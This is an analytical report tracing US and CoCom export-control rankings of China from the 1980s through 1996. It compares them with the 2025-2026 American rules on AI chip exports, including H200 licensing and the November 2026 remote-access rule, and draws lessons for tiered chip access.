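In May 1990 Bush approved a proposal to cut CoCom's industrial list drastically. The following month members removed 30 items from the list, eased controls on another 12 and agreed to replace the rest with a shorter "core list". On 1 September 1991 the Commerce Department relaxed its own rules to match for the Soviet Union, its former allies and China.

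The core list could reduce China's advantage over the Soviet Union, but it could also let China buy more advanced technology. Suppose CoCom had let members freely sell machines with a speed of 10 to the Soviet Union and 40 to China. A new general limit of 30 would shrink China's advantage without letting it buy anything more. A limit of 60 would end the advantage but let China buy faster machines than the green line had ever allowed, provided that members applied the new limit to China too.

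According to a briefing by the Hong Kong Department of Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1992), the new list had "to some extent eroded" China's preference, but where it loosened controls further than the green line, CoCom had generally let China benefit as well. China therefore still gained as members loosened controls for everyone, although they had stopped loosening them for China in particular.

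The wider change could have large commercial effects. According to the Congressional Research Service, a company shipped gas turbine engines to China under a general licence in early 1994, in a controversial deal worth as much as $2 billion.

### The dispute of 1992

In 1992 the United States proposed that CoCom reverse its order of preference and treat the former Soviet republics better than China. During routine reviews of the industrial list, members would raise the limits for Russia, Ukraine and the other republics until those limits exceeded China's. The proposal did not require members to lower any limit for China.

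The British briefing objected that the American motive was political rather than strategic. It predicted that Washington would point to China's record on weapons proliferation and defend the change as not "a roll-back". Both arguments had some merit, since China's missile exports were a security concern and no Chinese buyer would lose access to anything it could already get. But China would still have fallen in the ranking, and its buyers would have been behind Russian ones within a few reviews.

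Britain had a particular reason to care because it was due to return Hong Kong to China in 1997. British officials feared that other governments would increasingly see the territory as part of China and control exports to it accordingly. Hong Kong would lose less if the controls on China were looser by then. The briefing advised contesting the American proposal on strategic grounds, but not insisting if nobody else supported Britain.

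In June 1992 CoCom eased controls on exports to the former Soviet republics, including telephone equipment for international and long-distance calls, and set up a forum to help them develop their own export controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan, U.S. at Odds on Exports to Vietnam, China* (1992) reported that Japan wanted similar relaxations for China and Vietnam, where its companies hoped to expand. Western governments, especially the United States, replied that the two countries had not made enough progress on human rights and political reform.

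In 1980 officials had favoured China despite its one-party government because they were considering how a country's technology would affect the balance with Moscow. Now they were treating China's political system as a reason to hold back.

Washington did not tighten controls consistently. In October 1992, while settling a trade dispute with China, it promised to seek looser export controls in CoCom, including for China, and to extend a planned relaxation on telecommunications equipment to Chinese buyers. The American officials who wanted to sell more to China evidently still had influence.

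It is unclear whether CoCom ever formally adopted the American plan to treat the former Soviet republics more favourably than China. Later changes suggest that they mostly ended up with similar treatment. In December 1993 the Commerce Department raised the speed of computer that companies could export without an individual licence, and applied the same limit to China and other controlled destinations. In January 1994 CoCom eased controls on advanced telecommunications and fibre optics for both China and the former Soviet Union.

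### The end of CoCom and the move to Group D

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. The Clinton administration had proposed dissolving it the previous autumn. It argued that the West now needed to keep weapons and sensitive technology from states such as Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Libya, and to bring Russia into the control system. CoCom's former members kept using the old lists, but each government decided for itself what to license.

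The end of CoCom in March 1994 mattered more for China than anything in the sanctions law. The United States lost its veto over Japanese and German sales to China above the green line and could only object to them.

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in September 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. Members shared a control list and exchanged reports on their licences, but could not block one another's sales. An American official told the House Select Committee that members had a verbal understanding that the countries of concern were Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Libya. China was not among them, so a government that sold it advanced machine tools broke no common rule.

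The United States kept stricter controls on China than this, but it was loosening them as well. In December 1993 companies could send China computers that performed up to 67 million theoretical operations per second without an individual licence. In January 1996 the Commerce Department raised the limit to 2,000 million, and to 7,000 million for civilian buyers, about a hundred times the 1993 limit. It did so partly because computers had become faster and partly because the government had decided to concentrate on military users and weapons programmes.

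Some of the tightening in the 1990s took this more targeted form. Under a policy that Bush approved in December 1990, exporters needed a licence even for otherwise uncontrolled goods if they knew the buyer would use them for missiles or chemical or biological weapons. From 1997 the Commerce Department also published a list of organisations that might be involved in such work. A Chinese missile institute could therefore face much tighter rules than a Chinese bank, although both were in the same country group.

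China's group letter finally changed on 25 March 1996, when the Commerce Department published a complete rewrite of its export regulations. The new rules replaced the old groups and put China in Group D, for countries that raised particular concerns. China fell under three of the group's subgroups, which covered national security, chemical and biological weapons, and missile technology. Formally, this was a large drop from Group V, which China had shared with Japan and most of NATO.

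China lost little in practice from the change. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department meant to simplify the rules without changing policy. China had remained a controlled country for national security purposes throughout its years in Group V, so the new letter described its position more accurately. A new exception also let exporters send some security-controlled goods to civilian buyers in China without applying for a licence.

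The 1996 rules on computers put China in the third of four tiers, alongside the former Soviet Union. The two had last shared the same formal rank in 1980, before Carter moved China out of Group Y. Hong Kong, a year before its return to China, stayed in the second tier with Taiwan and could buy computers of up to 10,000 million operations per second without an individual licence.

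## How American rules rank countries for AI chip exports

China is still in Group D of the American export regulations, where the Commerce Department put it in 1996. The most important part of the group for AI chips is Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. It has more than 20 members, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). China is on it because of the arms ban that followed Tiananmen. Countries in D:5 now also face the strictest rules on the processors that companies use to train AI.

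The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting these chips in October 2022 and has rewritten the rules several times since. As of December 2026, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going and where the buyer has its headquarters. Since November it has also depended on whose computing the chip will do.

### Chip, destination and headquarters

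BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main controls start at 4,800. BIS also controls some chips with a lower TPP that pack a lot of processing into a small area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to get the same computing power.

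Exporters need a licence to ship chips above these limits to countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for a few that also belong to groups for close partners. D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 covers those that raise concerns about missile technology, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The requirement does not apply to Japan, Germany or India.

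BIS also looks at who owns the buyer. A company with its headquarters or parent company in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence wherever it wants the chips delivered. A Chinese firm therefore cannot avoid the controls by setting up a subsidiary in Tokyo. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

The table shows how the rules would apply to a large order of H200s in December 2026.

| Buyer | Location of the chips | Licence needed? |
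|---|---|---|
| Japanese company | Japan | No |
| American company | Malaysia | No, if the exporter reports the sale |
| Malaysian company | Malaysia | Yes, because of the destination |
| Chinese-owned company | Japan | Yes, because of the buyer's headquarters |
| Chinese company | China | Yes, for both reasons |
| Any company renting a large amount of computing power to Chinese firms | Anywhere | Yes, because of the use |

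The rules in the second, third and last rows date from November 2026. Before then, a Malaysian company could usually buy the chips without a licence and rent them to a Chinese company.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, would have sorted nearly every country into three tiers. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with different exceptions for each tier.

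The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners, among them Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy chips for use within the tier almost freely. The bottom tier was Macau and the D:5 countries, where officials would normally refuse a licence. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland. Ten European Union members were in the top tier and 17 were in the middle.

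Each middle-tier country had a quota for 2025 to 2027 that let it import chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million. This is equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s, which have the same processing performance as the H200. Once a country reached its quota, officials would refuse further licences. Governments could double the quota by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. A university or company could also buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these purchases did not count towards the quota.

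Companies could also get chips outside the quota by having BIS approve them as trusted operators of data centres, with requirements for physical security, cybersecurity and reporting. There were two kinds of approval:

- **Universal status** was for companies based in the top tier. One approval let a company build in any country outside the bottom tier, but it had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the top tier and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.
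- **National status** was open to companies based anywhere outside the bottom tier. It covered one country at a time, and the limit for each company would have risen to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

The rule ranked companies as well as countries. An American cloud company with trusted status could build a much larger data centre in Malaysia than the country's quota allowed, while a local competitor without that status had to share the quota. This gave both countries and companies a reason to accept American security conditions.

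Most of these requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that it was unclear which parts were still valid, since some had restated earlier guidance.

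BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, removing the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. It kept the worldwide reach of an older rule that applies American controls to chips made abroad with American technology, so Washington can still regulate a chip made in Taiwan that never enters the United States.

### H200 sales to China

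In January 2026 the administration loosened its treatment of China itself. Until then officials presumed they would refuse licences for chips as powerful as the H200. Under the new policy they consider applications for China and Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory, which often limits how fast it can run an AI model. The H200 is well under both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is above them, and officials still normally refuse licences for it.

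An applicant has to meet several conditions:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must certify that American customers have enough of them.
- Production for China must not take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- The total processing performance of the chips sent to China must not exceed half of what the exporter has sold of the same product in the United States.
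- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips to confirm their performance.

Testing also let Washington charge for the sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can tax chips from Taiwan when they enter the country on their way to China, and it set that tariff at 25 per cent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that President Trump and Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, brokered the arrangement, and that it infuriated those who wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power.

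Few chips were shipped to China in the first half of the year. In July Washington was licensing more buyers, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, called deliveries negligible. China was also limiting imports. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, after Beijing approved them individually. Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside mainland China. By August, Chinese chipmakers had taken much of the market.

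Sales then rose quickly and stopped. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of chips to China in its latest quarter and was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips came from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, well short of the 200,000 that ByteDance and Tencent alone were reportedly allowed.

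Nvidia still had its American licences when it halted shipments, so the halt was not a US refusal. The company also left Chinese data centres out of its next sales forecast (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*), but that is weak evidence about future sales. In August it had also forecast no revenue from them, and it went on to sell $2.4 billion (Stan 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*).

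### Five countries and an exemption for American companies

The January policy dealt with chips that Chinese companies bought openly, while the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 dealt with chips they obtained through other countries or used there. The November rule came during an investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed's subsidiaries funnelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

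BIS normally drafts export regulations, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described this rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The administration issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

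Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the risk of diversion there "higher-than-normal". Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also lets the Commerce Secretary add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS named the five countries in the licence requirement for chips instead of moving them into Group D, so their treatment for other goods did not change.

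Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in all five countries if the exporter reports the sale. The exemption covers the largest American cloud companies, so two neighbouring data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, can face different rules for the same chip. BIS presumably considers American companies easier to supervise and punish. The exemption also gives them an advantage over local competitors, who must wait for a licence.

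BIS threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule with further measures, including import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime". A downgrade could hurt a country more than the new chip licences do, because the same country groups apply to much of the control list. If Singapore were moved into Group D:1, for example, its companies could lose easier access to many other goods. BIS did not explain in its summary of the rule how it would distinguish a government that tolerates evasion from one that fails to detect it.

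### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

The rule also restricts remote access. Chinese companies could not freely import the best chips, but they could rent time on them in another country. BIS said in a 2009 opinion, and again in 2014, that the export regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the new rule narrows this position without entirely reversing it.

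BIS did so by regulating how the chips are used, so it did not have to declare that renting out a computer is an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The test is where the customer or its parent has its headquarters, and the data centre can be anywhere. Some early reports, including Johnson's, wrongly described this as a control on data centres in embargoed countries.

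Computing power is significant if its combined TPP exceeds 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Companies train leading AI models on tens of thousands of chips, so the limit also covers far smaller projects. BIS adds linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing work between sites it runs as a single system. A Chinese company might still be able to rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators.

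The obligation continues after delivery. A data centre that buys chips for other customers and later starts providing significant computing power to Chinese ones needs a licence at that point. Data centres already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements "contestable", which suggests that operators may challenge them.

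BIS will review applications case by case, so a Chinese company could in principle get permission to rent B200s in Malaysia, although officials would normally refuse to let it buy them. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. The exemption could cover much of what ByteDance and Chinese online retailers do abroad. It may be hard to police, because companies can use the same chips to train language models.

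A third set of changes affects chip factories, which already had to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. BIS has now given them fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer comes from a country that needs a licence for such chips. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have its AI chips made in a third country.

### Governments and investors respond

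The four South-East Asian governments mostly promised to cooperate. Singapore's ministries said they did not condone companies using the country to get around other states' laws. They were already seeking an exemption for Singaporean companies through talks with Washington about "trusted access" (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her country did not want to be a transit point for American chips bound for China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its likely effects. Its officials had earlier raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks with no processors.

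Malaysia has more at stake than most countries. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit, according to Mustaffa (2026) in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Before the rule came out, the government was already considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of powerful chips, 박 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*.

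Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply but questioned the accusation behind the rule. He said Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips illegally. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 24 November the US government put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist, three of them listed under Malaysia. The Malaysian government then told operators not to host or serve any of the seven.

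On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation. *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that he accepted a condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He refused any similar restriction on Chinese or other foreign investors. The November rule restricts chips going into Malaysia, largely exempts American buyers, and contains no such condition on American companies. Anwar may have been describing a separate part of his trade talks with Washington, or he may have misunderstood the rule.

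Investors had become cautious before BIS acted. On 13 November, three days before the rule became public, bankers said that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The Megaspeed affair and the expectation of new controls must therefore have caused the first shock. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa afterwards that capital had become more selective but "has not fled the market". A former manager of a Malaysian project was gloomier, thinking that up to half the capacity already signed for in South-East Asia might never be built. He suggested that operators may have contracted for large amounts of electricity in advance, with half of that capacity meant for Chinese clients. Data centres that serve social media and online shopping should be less exposed.

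Other companies were still working out what the rule required. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls in Malaysia for better guidance on licensing. Ang reported that Serene Nah, who runs the American data centre company Digital Realty in Asia-Pacific, told a roundtable in Singapore on 17 November that it was "still an interim rule".

Many members of Congress had wanted tighter controls well before November. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the Commerce Department explicit power over the remote use of controlled technology. That month, after the administration had opened the way for H200 sales, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress block chip exports to China, much as it can block arms sales. Morrison Foerster noted that by November observers were predicting "intense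 congressional oversight" of how the administration was handling chip diversion.

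## What the 1980s record implies for tiered chip access

Analysts who look to Cold War export controls for guidance on China disagree about how much those controls achieved. Marks, in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, credits them with a critical role in the West's victory over the Soviet Union and wants Washington to organise a new CoCom. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, say that even studies designed to measure the effect of export controls found no substantial evidence of one. They blame the Soviet lag in computing mainly on the Soviet system, which made poor use of what it bought or stole. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) saw Chinese factories struggle in a similar way in the 1980s, which gives Levin and colleagues some support.

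Neither work compares the country groups of the 1980s with the rules for AI chips. Marks describes Group V and the three licensing zones, but only as a stage in the growth of trade with China. Most lessons for chip tiers therefore have to be inferred from the two sets of rules, and similar rules may have different results.

### A better rank does not guarantee sales

When China joined Group V in 1983, it was the only member whose purchases still went through CoCom. OTA called the group a "catch-all category" because its members faced such different rules. More than three years later, applications for China that the Commerce Department referred to other agencies still took almost six months on average.

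The closest parallel for chips is the American decision of January 2026 to consider H200 sales to China case by case. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved more than 879,000. The announcement does not separate the rest into refused and pending requests. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the BIS tables, dated 11 May, marked the approved transactions "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion of chips, probably less than a tenth of the approved number, although that number also includes AMD chips.

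Similarly, in 1985 American companies shipped computers worth less than 5 per cent of the value that officials licensed. But China was partly responsible both times. Its organisations were short of foreign currency in the 1980s, and Beijing limited chip imports in 2026. A gap between approvals and shipments is therefore weak evidence that Washington failed to deliver what it promised.

A high rank can also matter a great deal. A Japanese company, for example, needs no licence to buy H200s for use in Japan. Rank is most likely to mislead in the middle tiers, where Washington has announced better treatment but still reviews each sale.

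### Fixed thresholds can become too strict or too loose

The two-times rule measured China's allowance against what the Soviet Union had bought before 1980, so the allowance fell further behind the market every year. BIS also sets its chip limits as fixed numbers. Its case-by-case policy for China stops at a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, which is about 58 per cent of the figure for Nvidia's B200 and would be only 29 per cent of the figure for a chip twice as powerful. As chips improve, China's relative access will shrink unless BIS raises the limit.

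An old threshold also covers more and more ordinary products over time. In the speech published by the Heritage Foundation, the speaker estimated that most controlled American exports in 1985 fell below the old green line for China. The speaker warned that excessive control could hurt American industry's ability to innovate, and thought this would do more damage in the long run than a slow leak of technology. OTA suggested that officials and companies plan how the limits for each important industry should change over the next five years.

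For chips, however, Washington may want the threshold to become outdated. Levin and colleagues say controls are meant to preserve "lead time", the number of years by which the United States is ahead. A fixed limit helps preserve that lead as American chips improve. The fixed baseline defeated the purpose of the two-times rule because Reagan wanted to give China better technology. Current policy mainly aims to hold China back.

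Even so, a fixed chip limit could become too loose, because AI developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Under the November rule, a Chinese company can rent up to 12 million TPP from a data centre abroad without a licence, and that amount will probably be enough to train more capable AI each year. BIS would have to follow progress in software as well as hardware to know whether its limit still made sense.

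### Other suppliers can delay an upgrade or undercut a downgrade

The United States proposed a preference for China to CoCom in March 1980, but members did not agree on a green line until December 1985. In the meantime, Washington could move China into a better group but could not remove the other members' vetoes. Britain's 1957 defection from the first China differential had shown how easily one ally could undermine stricter treatment.

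Agreement among governments did not guarantee that companies would obey. Marks recalls that a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg broke CoCom's rules by selling advanced milling machines to the Soviet Union, which used them to make its submarines quieter. By one estimate, the American military might have had to spend as much as $8 billion on new equipment to track the submarines.

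The United States no longer needs COCOM's approval, as it did in the 1980s, to move a country to a less restricted tier. It eased its rules on H200 chip exports to China in January 2026 on its own authority, although the first deliveries then had to wait for the Chinese government to approve the buyers.

A downgrade is harder for the United States to enforce alone. Cheng (2010), in *Export Controls and the Hard Case of China*, argued that unilateral American controls would probably fail because China could buy comparable technology elsewhere. He suggested offering European and Japanese companies more access to the American defence market in return for tighter controls. Marks also thinks unilateral controls will not be enough, because China is now closely tied to the world economy. China's trade with the United States grew from $5.2 billion in 1982 to $690.6 billion in 2022.

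This argument fits AI chips less well than most goods. In the early 1980s Japan's Hitachi could offer China a mainframe about as advanced as IBM's. Today two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design the chips in the House committee's records, and Taiwan's TSMC makes the leading models for both. American rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology. The United States can therefore act alone more effectively than it could in the 1980s, at least until Chinese chipmakers catch up. By August 2026 they had already taken much of their home market, and no agreement among American allies could stop them selling there.

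Countries between the two sides create a different problem. OTA warned in 1987 that several newly industrialising Asian economies outside CoCom were production sites and trading hubs for high technology. It counted Singapore among the newly industrialised economies, and in November 2026 BIS introduced a chip licence for five countries, including Singapore.

In 1976 a Pentagon task force, quoted by Levin and colleagues, advised the United States to release to neutral countries only technology it would willingly send directly to communist ones. That would have left two tiers, allies and everyone else. The November rule is much milder, since BIS will consider applications and largely exempts American companies, but it responds to the same fear that a neutral country will pass technology on.

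### Ranks can outlive their reasons

In 1979 an article in *Foreign Affairs*, which Levin and colleagues cite, warned that it would be dangerous to use export controls to build up China at the Soviet Union's expense. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, but China was still benefiting from the green line in 1992 and apparently stayed in Group V until 1996.

A low rank can also outlast its original purpose. China is in Country Group D:5 because of the arms ban that followed the Tiananmen killings. In *Export Controls and National Security Strategy in the 21st Century* (2020), written while he was an assistant secretary of state, Ford distinguishes "pressures" from "impediments". Pressures punish a government or push it to change its behaviour, while impediments limit capabilities that could threaten the United States. Ford counts the 1989 sanctions as pressures and current technology controls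 on China as impediments. By this classification, BIS is deciding where to apply an impediment by using a list that includes China because of a pressure.

This could matter if Washington ever lifted the arms ban and removed China from D:5 without changing the chip rules. Exporters would still need licences to send advanced chips to China, because it is also in other restricted groups. But a Chinese headquarters would no longer trigger a licence requirement for chips sent to a Chinese-owned company in Japan, and data centres abroad could rent unlimited computing power to Chinese companies. BIS could prevent this by naming China in the rules, if it acted in time.

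But a long-lived rank is not necessarily a mistake. Trade gave Washington a reason to keep favouring China after the strategic case for it had weakened. Sudden changes have also harmed chip policy more than old ranks have. Washington made three major changes to the policy between May 2025 and November 2026. A company planning a data centre might prefer a slightly outdated rule to another new one. Cheng wants the government to state its reasons for each restriction and regularly reconsider which goods it controls. Such reviews would expose outdated ranks, but they could also make the rules less stable.

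### What a country keeps after a downgrade

OTA told Congress in 1987 that if China became hostile again, "the present system can adapt to the change". This was true of new sales, which Washington could stop or limit. But Washington had no practical way to recover computers already in China, or the skills of people who had learned to use them.

A simple calculation shows how much a buyer of AI chips might keep. Suppose a country imports 100,000 H200s at once, a third more than the 75,000 Nvidia chips that BIS approved for Tencent. Two years later, Washington downgrades the country and ends all sales. Assume that:

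- 5 per cent of the remaining chips fail each year.
- The country keeps the rest running and cannot get new chips elsewhere.
- The best chips on the world market double in performance every two years.

The last assumption roughly matches the step from the H200 to the B200, which has about 2.3 times the H200's processing performance. The table also shows the result if performance doubles every three years instead.

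| Time since import | H200s still working | Equivalent in newest chips, doubling every two years | Equivalent in newest chips, doubling every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At import | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 years (downgrade) | 90,000 | 45,000 | 57,000 |
| 4 years | 81,000 | 20,000 | 32,000 |
| 6 years | 74,000 | 9,000 | 18,000 |

Four years after the downgrade, the country's chips can do only as much as 9,000 of the newest ones, or twice that if chips improve more slowly. Most of the decline comes from progress elsewhere, since even if none of the H200s failed, they would match only 12,500 of the newest chips after six years.

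For some purposes, the number of working chips matters more than how they compare with other countries' chips. A weapons laboratory can finish a given calculation on an H200 just as quickly after another country buys something better. If the chips run constantly, about 63 per cent of the work they do in their first six years comes after the downgrade. The downgraded country also keeps any AI models it trained before then. A downgrade would therefore preserve an American lead fairly well but would be poor at preventing a particular military use.

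Supporters of chip sales can also use this calculation. Imported chips lose much of their relative value within a few years, whereas know-how can stay useful for decades. China put its version of the Spey engine into a fighter-bomber more than 25 years after buying the technology. If Washington expects relations to worsen, it has more reason to worry about selling the means to make chips than about selling chips.

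### How chips differ from the mainframes of the 1980s

The computers that American firms leased to China in the 1980s stood on Chinese soil, so cutting off a customer would have meant recovering the hardware. A data centre that rents out computing power can cut off a customer without recovering anything. The November 2026 rule also covers data centres that were already serving Chinese companies, so Washington can apply a new restriction to chips installed long ago. However, a customer could download a trained model before losing access.

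Renting could therefore be a middle tier between buying chips and having no access. Washington could let a country's companies rent chips that it did not trust them to own, and end the rentals if relations worsened. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it aimed in November to align the rules on remote access more closely with the rules on physical shipments. It still left some room for a middle tier by promising to consider applications case by case.

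Buyers also need software, spare parts and network equipment to keep a large group of chips running. If Washington cut off this support at the downgrade and the annual failure rate rose from 5 to 20 per cent, only about 37,000 of the 100,000 chips would still work four years later, instead of 74,000. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for China, because installed software would keep running and Chinese engineers could do many of the repairs.

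Skill shortages were a bigger obstacle in the 1980s. Levin and colleagues explain that a modern computing centre in 1985 needed hardware, software and communications engineers, as well as analysts and technical managers. The Soviet Union struggled to assemble and manage such teams, and some Chinese computers stood idle for lack of trained staff. China now has many experienced AI engineers, so losing foreign support would probably hurt a smaller middle-tier country more than it would hurt China.

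Because so few companies supply the best chips, officials can count those chips more easily than they could count computers in the 1980s, which makes quotas more practical. But having so few suppliers also gives a company like Nvidia, whose chief executive helped broker the H200 arrangement, unusual influence over the rules.

### Broad country tiers

Because country tiers are simple, exporters can find out quickly whether they need a licence, and officials do not have to examine every sale to a close ally. A government can also offer a country a better tier in return for stronger security or export controls, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done.

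The 1980s China record gives only limited support to tiering chip access by country. China's move to Group V signaled goodwill, but the green zone did more to speed up licensing because it let the Commerce Department approve ordinary goods without consulting other agencies. The record therefore supports sorting goods by technical level more than it supports sorting countries.

A country tier also gives very different buyers the same starting rank, such as a Malaysian university and a company secretly buying for a Chinese firm. Public ranks can cause offence too. In the 1980s officials kept the list of goods in China's red zone secret partly to avoid this. Partner governments later protested against the Diffusion Rule.

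### Company-level licensing

When regulators approve companies, they focus on the organisation that will control the chips. They can reward a careful operator in a risky country and exclude a dishonest one in a friendly country.

In the 1980s the Commerce Department proposed something similar to company-level licensing. It wanted to let exporters with internal controls against misuse use distribution licences for China. OTA agreed that exporters would need a similar arrangement to sell green-zone goods to "trusted Chinese consignees". Congress would have had to change the law first, and after Tiananmen it opposed bulk licences for China. The 1980s record therefore offers no real test of company-level licensing.

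The 1980s record suggests that choosing trustworthy companies would be difficult. By 1987, Chinese weapons factories were also making consumer goods. Cheng describes a long-standing Chinese policy of integrating civilian and military industry, under which commercial companies do military work because they are better at it. A company could therefore truthfully call itself commercial and still help the armed forces.

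The recent chip approvals raise the same problem. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were approved buyers and are also on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Citing Bloomberg Law, it adds that some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. Being listed does not prove that a company would use its chips for military purposes, but the later listings show that an approval can go out of date. The House committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with sales, so officials would have to vet intermediaries as well as buyers.

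### Case-by-case review

Reviewing each sale lets officials consider the chip, the buyer and the intended use together, and attach conditions. OTA noted that Washington had authorised a supercomputer for weather forecasting in India, and suggested that a similar sale to China could come with limits on who had access to the machine. A fixed technical limit would have ruled out such a sale or allowed it without safeguards.

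The drawbacks were delay and inconsistency. OTA found that other countries could generally decide even sophisticated cases within a few weeks, while the United States often took months and sometimes years. Exporters also had trouble learning from earlier decisions because the government kept licensing information confidential, as it usually still does. The public learned who could buy the 879,000 chips only because the House committee's chairman used a legal power to release the records.

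Officials who review sales one at a time can also miss their combined effect, as OTA warned in 1987. EconoTimes found in the released records that Tencent was approved to buy 75,000 Nvidia chips and one of its wholly owned subsidiaries another 75,000 from AMD. ByteDance and one of its subsidiaries were approved for the same two amounts. The BIS cap on each exporter's sales to China does not limit how many chips one buyer can buy from several exporters. A running total for each parent company would give reviewers a better idea of what they were approving.
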